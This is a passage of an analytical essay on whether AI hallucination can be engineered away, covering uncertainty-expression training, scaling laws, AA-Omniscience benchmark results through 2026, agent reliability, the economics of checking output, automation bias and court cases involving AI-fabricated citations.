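Teaching a model to hedge is also tricky. Fixed training examples might teach it to express doubt about a fact it knows well, or to attach "I think" to every unusual name regardless of its confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids fixed labels. The model gives a confidence score for each sentence, and training rewards scores that match the consistency of its repeated answers. The model also predicts how faithful its scores are, and training gives extra weight to good responses for which that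 prediction is accurate. Another model then rewrites the scores as ordinary phrases.

The reported gains over standard reinforcement learning reach 63% at best, and accuracy did not suffer in tests on ten tasks. These results suggest that developers can train models to express doubt more honestly. But the method can't do much about an error the model repeats every time, because consistent answers count as high confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them.

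Users may also find constant hedging annoying. Yona and colleagues suggest that in a long answer the model could flag just the doubtful date or line of code.

### Fewer errors without fewer right answers

Yona and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with results from 2025, and even then some errors could be removed with little loss of right answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini and almost as many right ones. A single model could make the same improvement just by declining questions if its AUROC were about 0.79, which is well within the published range. The least confident answers are mostly wrong, so a model loses few right answers by dropping them. After that, each further cut tends to remove more right answers, and gpt-5-thinking-mini still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

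The strongest counter-evidence is from late 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon made far fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience while answering about as many questions correctly. This shows that a model can make far fewer errors without giving far fewer right answers. It doesn't refute the conjecture that no model can perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, since Gemini still makes errors. It also doesn't prove that Gemini recognises its own mistakes better, because Gemini might instead know more and decline some questions it would have got right. Comparing the two models' confidence scores on the same questions would help settle this.

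The theorems prove something narrower than the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They show that no model can be right on every computable question, and that a calibrated base model must make errors on facts that follow no pattern. Neither result sets a minimum error rate for a system that can look things up, check its answer against a source and decline to answer. It remains a conjecture that such a system must always give up many right answers to become reliable, and the newest models have weakened the case for it. But the engineering argument omits part of why those models improved, because a model also has to detect when it should not answer, and developers have to reward it for declining.

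## Whether grounding improves predictably with investment

The third premise of the engineering argument is that improvement continues predictably as spending rises. A company that relies on this premise when it starts a two-year project needs a rough idea of how often models will be wrong in two years.

Showing that grounding improves predictably with investment requires more than a falling error rate. The measure has to stay the same, so that a 10% error rate means the same thing at the end of the project as at the start. Someone then has to fit a curve relating the error rate to something people can plan, such as model size, money or time. Finally, the curve has to predict results that were not used to fit it, because it is easy to fit a curve to known results.

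### What scaling laws predict

The best-known curves of this kind are scaling laws. *Predictable Confabulations*, a 2026 paper that relates factual recall to model size and to how common a topic is, traces them to Kaplan and colleagues, who found that language models improve as a power law in model size, data and computation. What improves is the average loss. The loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For model size *N*, the simplest power law is

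*L* = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

so each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by the same percentage. Developers can use such a curve to estimate the loss of a large model from the losses of smaller ones.

Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model knows a particular fact. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens contains one obscure date. A small model gives the correct date a probability of 1 in 500, a loss of about 6.2, and a larger model gives it 1 in 2, a loss of about 0.7. The larger model has nearly learned the date, but this lowers the average loss for the page by only 0.0055. Slightly better predictions of commas and common words could lower it by the same amount.

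Loss also doesn't measure whether a model declines to answer when it should. Ordinary text contains few refusals, and developers mostly teach models to decline in later training, which these curves don't cover.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the number of facts a model can memorise grows linearly with its size. It also grows with the number of epochs (complete passes through the training facts), steeply at first and then levelling off at about 1,000 epochs. Below about 35 epochs, the model could accurately memorise almost nothing. When the researchers gave a model 10% more facts than their fitted curve predicted it could hold, it failed to memorise them all, even with 3,000 epochs.

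Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar regularity in models trained on invented biographies. When the models saw each fact 1,000 times, none stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter, and storing a dataset of *B* bits took no more than about *B*/1.8 parameters.

These laws succeed within their range, which covers only tidy facts that a model sees hundreds of times. On the web, a model's recall of a fact also depends on how often other facts appear. *Predictable Confabulations* cites a "law of knowledge overshadowing", by which common knowledge suppresses the recall of related but rarer facts. For example, a model might give a small-town bridge the opening date of a famous one nearby.

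Weller and colleagues fitted a curve relating the number of dimensions in an embedding to the largest document collection a search can handle. They estimate limits of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, which implies that the limit grows with roughly the cube of the number of dimensions. But they extrapolated the curve from small collections, and it shows only what a search could return at best, not how often a model will use the returned passages correctly.

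### A year of AA-Omniscience

None of these laws predicts how often a model will state something false instead of declining. Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience to measure that, and a year of its results shows how regular the improvement has been.

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. An automated agent running on GPT-5 turned facts from authoritative sources into questions with one short answer, and discarded or rewrote ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough.

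Models answer without documents, search or other tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models, the scores barely changed. The test therefore measures parametric knowledge and abstention consistently, but it can't show whether retrieval or longer context helps.

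The table shows the leader by net score from the launch to November 2026. The shares of wrong answers and some other figures are calculated from the published scores. The upper limits in Astra's row are based on its ranking outside the top three for accuracy in September.

| Date | Leader | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
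| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 65% at most | 21% at most | 60% at most |
| November 2026 (revised test) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Between the launch and Jackson and colleagues' August results, the leading score rose by 38 points, about 29 from more right answers and 9 from fewer wrong ones. The engineering argument predicts this kind of progress, since larger models know more. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested at the launch that Grok 4's lead in accuracy might come from more parameters and training computation. The next gain, however, came from fewer wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon gave less than a quarter as many as Claude Fable 5, though it also got fewer questions right.

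The hallucination rate rose between November 2025 and August 2026, although the share of all questions answered wrongly fell. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model didn't get right, and those questions shrank from 64% to 35% of the test. Because the rate can rise even when a model gives fewer wrong answers, the share of all questions answered wrongly is a better guide to the trend.

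The measure itself has also changed. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both scored 39% for accuracy in the original paper and 41% on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and 16 on the March leaderboard. That leaderboard also gave Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%. The launch results rule this out, so it was probably a missing value. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade its tests and reported slightly higher scores on the tests it had updated.

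The biggest change came with version 1.1 in October 2026, which removed questions that had become too easy. This version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models scored lower on it, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 on Jackson and colleagues' September leaderboard to 46. Differences of two or three points between dates therefore mean little, but a difference of 20 or 30 points is almost certainly real.

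### GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon

In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a net score of 20 and an accuracy of 57%, the highest accuracy of any model. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so GPT-5.5 answered 37% wrongly. That is 37 of the 43 percentage points it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of 86%.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *c* is the share of right answers, the share of wrong ones is 0.11 × (1 − *c*), so

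*c* − 0.11 × (1 − *c*) = 0.54

and *c* is about 0.59. Out of 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 570 | 370 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 586 | 46 | 368 |

Someone who relied on GPT-5.5's answers would have been misled about two times in five, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon's. The two models answered different versions of the test, but that can't explain much of the gap. Removing easy questions should have made Carbon's task harder, and changing the questions doesn't force a model to answer instead of declining.

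This is one of the largest improvements cited in the debate over hallucination, and it took about six months. Nothing in the earlier results pointed to a gain of this size, which is a problem for anyone trying to forecast error rates.

### Size, price and general ability

Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models tend to be more accurate but don't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models allow a closer look because they belong to one family and their sizes are public. The first two results for each model come from Jackson and colleagues' March leaderboard:

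| Parameters | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13% | 80% | 70% |
| 9 billion | 15% | 82% | 70% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 80% | 63% |
| 35 billion | 20% | 84% | 67% |
| 122 billion | 25% | 85% | 64% |
| 397 billion | 31% | 89% | 61% |

Accuracy rose by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Bojie Li found a gain of about 16 points on his own questions, so the gain depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The hallucination rate also rose, and larger models were no better at declining to answer questions they couldn't answer correctly.

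Commercial model families show a similar pattern. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 80%, against 42% for GPT-5 mini and 49% for GPT-5 nano. In the Claude 4.5 family, the rate rose from 26% for Haiku to 47% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. Part of this rise again comes from the shrinking denominator, since Sonnet and Opus were each wrong on about 32% of all questions. But GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of all questions and GPT-5 mini on only 33%, so the larger model also gave more false answers.

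Price is a slightly better guide to net score. Models that cost more to run on the test tended to score higher, although the cheap Claude 4.5 Haiku beat GPT-5 at high effort. Paying for more reasoning from the same model doesn't always help. Moving GPT-5.2 from medium effort to its highest setting added about 6 right answers and 7 wrong ones per 100 questions.

General ability also predicts the hallucination rate poorly. Jackson and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad index of ability but badly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. Gemini 3 Flash was among the most accurate models in March, but TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for it. By the March figures, it was wrong on about 42% of all questions.

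Measures of general ability look much smoother. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, a table of record scores on a capability index, the record for models without a reasoning stage rises in small steps from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 132.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024. But records can only go up, because lower scores are left out. The same is true of the best net scores on AA-Omniscience, as long as the test stays the same. A customer who stays with one developer can still see error rates go back up.

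### Sudden changes between versions

The March leaderboard shows how much a model's hallucination rate can change from one version to the next while its accuracy hardly moves:

| Models | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 56% to 55% | 91% to 50% | 40% to 22% |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 29% to 27% | 90% to 34% | 64% to 25% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash to its February 2026 version | 25% to 20% | 91% to 48% | 68% to 39% |
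| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 41% to 38% | 82% to 51% | 49% to 32% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38% to 44% | 51% to 80% | 32% to 45% |

The last row compares GPT-5.1 at high effort with GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, and this difference in settings accounts for some of the increase. Even so, GPT-5.2 gave more wrong answers than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.5 later had a higher hallucination rate than either.

Training for abstention is the most likely cause of the large falls. Accuracy on this test rises with model size, so if much larger models had caused the falls, accuracy should have risen too. In the first four rows it fell slightly, which is expected when models decline more questions, including some they would have answered correctly. The MiMo result is especially strong evidence for this, because the February version kept its name and was presumably the same size.

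Gemini 4 Carbon fits the same pattern. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro to Carbon, the share of questions answered correctly changed little (56%, 55% and 59%), while the share answered wrongly fell from 40% to 22% to 5%. Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate than Carbon, 4%, but its net score was no higher than 46, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right. It seems to have declined more questions than Carbon did.

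This explanation is an inference from the scores, not a developer's account of what changed. Developers alter many things at once, and a larger model might also be better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly. Carbon probably differed from GPT-5.5 in more than a stricter rule for declining to answer, since that rule alone would have had to remove nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5.5's wrong answers and almost none of its right ones.

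Developers now have a commercial reason to work on abstention. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's general ranking of models, and a third of that 15% depends on the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues called for this kind of scoring. Such scoring could produce more honest models, or models that are cautious mainly on short factual questions like those in the test.

Even if training choices matter this much, money still helps because it pays for training. But anyone forecasting grounding from spending would also have to predict what each developer will reward in training.

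### Straight lines and later data

Nielsen extended a straight line through error rates on summaries and forecast that they would reach zero in 2027. AA-Omniscience tests memory, so it can't show whether he was right about summaries, but it can show how well his method works on newer results.

He used one line for model size, in which the hallucination rate falls by 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Among the Qwen3.5 models, it rose by nearly 5 points. That excludes the version with 0.8 billion parameters, which got 1% right and declined to answer most of the rest. Including it would make the rise much steeper. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell by about 4 points for each tenfold increase. At that pace, the 397-billion-parameter model would need to grow tenfold more than 14 times to reach zero, though this is not a forecast. The same method gives a rising or falling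 line depending on the denominator.

His other line plotted the error rate against time. On AA-Omniscience, the leader was wrong on 31% of questions in mid-November 2025 and 22% in early March 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at the end of November 2026. It gives 8 or 9% for mid-August, when the leader was still wrong on 22%, and about 2% for 1 November, when Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on about 5%.

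The November prediction came close only because of Carbon. On the same leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and was still wrong on about 22% of the questions. A company that had planned around the line would have been badly disappointed in August, and would have got close to the predicted result in November only if it was using Carbon.

A longer series might support a better curve. So far, error rates have generally fallen, but in uneven steps, each of which probably depends on a decision inside one company. It would be reasonable to bet on lower rates in two years, but much less reasonable to sign a contract that depends on a particular rate.

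### Capable agents that are hard to rely on

Unpredictability also matters for agents, which carry out tasks. Suppose an agent handles 100 kinds of refund request and succeeds 80% of the time. If it always fails on the same 20 kinds, the company can send those to its staff. If it has an 80% chance of success on each kind, the company can't tell which requests need checking, and the chance of five successes in a row on any one kind is only about 33%.

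Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the consistency for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

which they average over all tasks. The first refund agent would score 1 and the second 0.36, although both have an accuracy of 80%. Their overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness (how well an agent copes with rephrased instructions, failed tools and changed data formats) and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results).

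Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on 165 GAIA tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, which makes their results vary more from run to run.

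The results on confidence are the most relevant to grounding. After each task, the agents rated how likely they were to have succeeded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. An agent can therefore estimate its average success more accurately without getting better at telling which of its results are wrong.

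The overall score has several limitations. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so the robustness part of the score had little room to rise. The score also leaves out safety, where recent models broke far fewer rules. Only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks were used, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident than they were, since a faulty answer key can mark a confident, correct agent as wrong. Both sets measure whether an agent completes a task, not whether a source supports what the agent says.

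A defender of the engineering argument could also reply that enough capability would bring reliability with it. This is true near the top of the scale, where an agent that succeeded 99% of the time on each task would have a consistency of 0.96. The gap between capability and reliability matters in the middle, where an agent is worth using but fails too unpredictably to leave unsupervised, and two years of rapid progress have not closed it.

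### When a harder test replaces a solved one

Defenders also object to much of the evidence in this debate because researchers replace a test with a harder one once models do well on it, so published error rates can stay high however good the models become. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis dropped three tests (general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition programming) from its general index and added harder ones, including AA-Omniscience.

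Suppose the best model gets 90% of a pool of 10,000 questions right, and researchers build a new test from the 1,000 it missed. That model scores zero on the new test. If its successor gets half of those questions right and still answers the other 9,000 correctly, the error rate on the whole pool falls from 10% to 5%, but the published result is a 50% failure rate on the new test.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The same announcement presented the FACTS suite, on which every model scored below 70% overall. The overall score alone does not show the improvement within the suite. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor on questions that allowed search and 35% fewer on questions answered from memory.

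The objection is right about error rates on deliberately hard tests, including *HALLUHARD* and AA-Omniscience. Those rates don't show how often an ordinary user will get a false answer, and nobody can measure progress by comparing scores on an old test with scores on its harder replacement.

The selection of hard questions explains less about hallucination rates, because a model can still respond that it doesn't know the answer. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions after instructions to admit ignorance instead of guessing, and Carbon's result shows that a model can do far better on similar questions. Selection may still raise the rate somewhat, because filtering for questions that models miss also picks out those they answer confidently but wrongly.

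Replacing tests also makes forecasting harder for both sides. Models eventually get nearly everything right on a fixed test, so it no longer distinguishes them, but changing the test breaks the series of scores, as happened with AA-Omniscience after less than a year. A company can avoid some of this by keeping a private set of questions from its own work and giving them to every new model. After several releases it would have a record of how the errors that matter to it have changed, though it would still be guessing about the next release.

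## How low the error rate must fall

Suppose the newest model is wrong 1% of the time on a company's private test. The fourth premise of the engineering argument is that the remaining error soon becomes small enough for people to rely on the output. Whether 1% is small enough depends on how much harm a mistake does, how much work it takes to find one, and how many steps of the work have to be right.

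### When to stop checking

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *L* the loss if the mistake gets through, and *c* the cost of checking the claim. If a check always finds the mistake, it pays for itself when

*p* × *L* > *c*

so people can reasonably stop checking once *p* falls below *c*/*L*. The costs in this table are illustrative, apart from the loss on a court citation.

| Claim | Cost of a check | Cost of an error | Stop checking below |
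|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | $1 | $5 | 20% |
| Answer about a refund | $2 | $40 | 5% |
| Citation in a court filing | $25 | $3,000 | 0.8% |
| Drug dose | $5 | $1,000,000 | 0.0005% |

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 158 American decisions with a recorded payment over AI errors in a lawyer's filing. The median payment was $3,000. This figure overstates the expected loss from an error, since many errors go unnoticed, but it leaves out the harm to the client and the lawyer's reputation.

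OpenAI reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims on ordinary requests were incorrect. That rate would be low enough for the refund, borderline for the citation and far too high for the dose. The fourth premise is therefore already true for some uses, but for others it may not be true for decades.

### A document that takes longer to check than to write

A consultant needs a briefing with 60 factual claims. She could read the sources and write it herself in four hours. A model can draft it in two minutes, but checking the draft would take her five hours at five minutes a claim, the pace of the two postgraduates in Fan and colleagues' study. Using the model would therefore take about an hour longer than writing the briefing herself.

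A more accurate model might get only one of the 60 claims wrong instead of six, but she would still have to check them all because she wouldn't know which one was wrong. Checking a sample is quicker but unsafe. If three claims are wrong and she checks 12 at random, she has about a 51% chance of missing all three.

Faster checks would help much more. If the draft quoted the exact sentence behind each claim and linked to the page, a check might take one minute, and the whole job would take about an hour. Marking doubtful claims would also help, but only as far as the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

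### Fifty steps in a row

Many tasks fail if any one step fails. An agent that closes a company's monthly accounts might take 50 steps, each using the result of the one before. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of a perfect run is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run rises to about 95%. For a 99% chance, the agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets an agent do a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

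Both assumptions matter. If the same 1% of steps went wrong but all the errors fell in one run out of a hundred, 99% of runs would be perfect. Correcting errors can help just as much. If a test after each step caught nine out of ten errors and the agent fixed them, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would get 99.9% right without a better model. Errors are easier to catch in programming, where code often fails visibly, than in a chain of written judgments.

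When nothing catches an error, later steps build on it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's wrong judgment can carry over into its actions, its evaluation of them and its next plan. The person who receives the finished accounts may see no trace of the faulty step.

### Why rarer errors can do more harm

Users can end up acting on more false answers from a more accurate model if they check its answers less often. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and its wary users check 95% of the answers, so five errors get through. A better model makes only ten errors in 1,000 answers, but its users trust it more and check only 20% of them, so eight errors get through.

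Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated output *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it has two forms, following wrong advice and missing problems that the system didn't flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure it, which is to count how often people drop a correct judgment because the system disagrees.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. This supports part of the argument about rare errors, because a long run of good answers should improve people's view of a tool and so make them less likely to correct its mistakes. But the experiment doesn't establish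 how far checking declines as errors become rarer.

There is also evidence that people check AI output more carefully when the work matters to them. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in tasks such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. The four that found none all gave experts tasks from their own field, and the three studies that found bias among such experts found only weak evidence of it.

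Task design also affects how much people over-rely on a system. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was much easier than working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they saw the system's recommendation also reduced it.

### False citations in court

Some lawyers don't look up every case they cite, even though they can and are experts with a great deal to lose. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, says this happens because AI is "just too good — but not perfect".

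Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on false material from generative AI. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

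The total number of cases is still rising, but more slowly. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth before her article was published. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reports a fall in the second and third quarters. Earlier projections of continued growth now look less certain, including the estimate of 1,200 to 1,300 American cases by the end of 2026 in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

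The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but the fourth quarter, which began on 1 October, had only 117 cases. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, at least 33 of the added cases date from before October. A similar number of late additions would make the fall since the first quarter smaller but would not reverse it.

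### One brief with 21 errors

*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) describes a typical recent case in unusual detail. Jennifer Walker Elrod is chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A lower court had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 because he had not properly investigated a client's claim of identity theft before suing. A colleague at the firm wrote the reply brief for the appeal.

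The appeals court set the payment aside in January 2026. But the judges had also found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief. These included claims that an earlier court had reversed a penalty, when it had upheld it, and that the other side had never served a formal motion for sanctions, when it had.

The lawyer first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She later named several websites and said she had used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges read the summaries of the cited cases on three of those sites and found none of the false quotations. They concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief, that she had checked nothing, and that her answers had been evasive. She had to pay $2,500.

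None of the 21 errors was an invented case, so checking that each cited case existed would not have caught any of them. The failures were in content grounding, not reference grounding. Elrod writes that false quotations and false statements of law, attributed to real cases, are now common and harder to recognise than fake cases. LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, which Legal Reader summarises, still found that invented cases were the most common type, at 53%, followed by misrepresented cases at 26% and false quotations at 20%.

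*Fletcher* also shows why people may check too little even when checking is worthwhile. The lawyer saved herself hours of reading, while the judges spent what Elrod calls "tremendous effort" looking for the source of the quotations. Someone who saves time by not checking, but doesn't bear the loss when there are errors, has reason to stop checking too early, and a fine moves some of that loss back to her.

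### What the count can't separate

The number of cases depends on how many people use AI to write filings, how often false material stays in the final version, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Model quality mainly affects the second of these.

In surveys by the State Bar of Texas, the share of attorneys using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to KSAT's *Appeals court flags AI-generated fake cases in San Antonio ISD lawsuit* (2026). If twice as many filings involve AI and the number of cases with AI errors stays the same, the error rate per AI-assisted filing has halved. But the surveys leave out the largest group, people representing themselves, who accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's October count, compared with 587 for lawyers.

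Changes in detection could have pushed the count up or down. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for false citations, which raises the count. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the growth in 2025, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But courts rarely reread old briefs, so earlier errors could easily have gone unnoticed. If errors are shifting from fake cases to subtly wrong descriptions of real ones, the count could fall while many errors remain.

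The figures are also delayed. The *Fletcher* decision came about five months after the brief, so one quarter's figures partly reflect the models and habits of an earlier quarter.

Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. His assessment is more persuasive because he has built an automatic citation checker and would gain from more alarm. Fines and publicity may also have made people more careful, and we can't tell from the database how much each factor contributed. But a falling count while use is growing is good evidence for the engineering argument, unless courts are missing many more errors than before.

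The cases are few compared with the number of lawsuits. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) makes this point about an earlier total of 719, but adds that false law is dangerous because of the undetected cases. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were or how many errors courts missed.

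### Checking with a second model

In *Brooks v. Lowes*, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a law clerk found invented quotations in a brief that Claude had drafted. The lawyer told Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The new version contained seven false or misrepresented quotations, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined the lawyer $1,000.

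In a proper automatic check, a second model reads each claim alongside passages from the document cited for it, as *HALLUHARD*'s judge does. It then decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it unsettled. The system can remove the claims that fail, send them back for correction or flag them for a person to review.

Ordinary software can do part of this without a model's judgment, by looking up whether a case exists and searching the opinion for a quotation. In LawDistrict's analysis, invented cases and false quotations made up 73% of the errors, so these two checks could in principle catch most of them. Text searches would also have exposed most of the errors in *Fletcher*. To catch the other 27%, where a brief misdescribes a real case, a person or a model has to read the opinion.

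When an automatic checker removes a bad citation, it also needs to remove the claim the citation supported or find a real source for it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, the court held that deleting fake cases while keeping the statements of law they had supported did not count as a correction.

Published accuracy figures for model checkers vary with the task. *HALLUHARD*'s judge agreed with people on 88% of verdicts about content, and the detector for hospital summaries agreed with physicians on about 97% of claims in a very small sample. The usefulness of such a checker also depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose a checker is right 88% of the time, both on claims that have support and on claims that don't:

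| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Good claims flagged | False alarms, of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 12 | 108 | 55% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 119 | 93% |

Deleting every flagged claim from the worse model's output cuts the error rate from 10% to about 1.5%, but also removes 108 correct claims. With the better model, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. A checker therefore has to improve along with the model it checks, or people will learn to ignore it.

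The table assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the writer's. But models are trained on much of the same text, so two of them may overlook the same exception in a contract or repeat the same popular myth. Suppose any model of this kind would accept 40 of the 100 unsupported claims. The checker then misses those 40 and 12% of the other 60, about 47 in total instead of 12. A second checker with the same accuracy would cut the 12 to between one and two if its mistakes were independent, but would cut the 47 only to about 41.

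Reading the source should reduce this overlap, because the checker no longer has to rely on the same memory as the writer. But it can't eliminate the overlap, since both models may misread the same sentence or rely on the same outdated page. A model can also defer to another system, much as people do. *Trusting the Tool* examines this in models that use an analysis program to look for security flaws in code. It tests remedies borrowed from research on people, including having the model give its verdict before it sees the program's result.

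### People make mistakes too

In 2024, the Fifth Circuit published a notice reminding lawyers to check their filings for accuracy. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) points out that the notice cited the wrong rule. A digit was apparently missing, so the citation led to a rule about bankruptcy appeals instead of one about lawyers' conduct. A large law firm copied the citation and built the bankruptcy rule into its analysis, and the court still hadn't corrected the notice more than two years later. There is no evidence that AI was involved.

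Defenders of the engineering argument are right that unchecked human work is the fair comparison for many tasks. A missing digit is a milder failure than 16 invented quotations, but courts let staff write notices without requiring a zero error rate. Charlotin himself doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. He told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some lawyers who file them still win because they are right on the merits.

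Many uses also tolerate errors. Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, told KIOS that AI is undeniably useful for combing through large amounts of evidence. A tool that picks out 200 promising emails from a million saves weeks of work even if 50 are irrelevant, because a lawyer will read all 200 anyway. The emails it misses are a bigger worry. Patrice is much less comfortable with agents that do a legal job from start to finish, since people can't catch mistakes in steps they never see.

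Rapid adoption suggests lawyers find AI worth using despite having to check its output, though it doesn't prove they are right. Trials with doctors measure the benefit more directly. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than without it, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

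These results support the optimists more on quality than on cost, because a hospital also has to pay for any extra time. Reviews of many such studies found an average benefit on several measures of diagnosis, but the results varied widely and there was a substantial risk that disappointing ones went unpublished.

In the 2026 trial, doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, which also complicates the case for human checking. For some tasks, routine human checks may therefore add cost without improving the answers much, and a hospital might do more good by reserving its doctors' attention for the decisions where a mistake would be worst.
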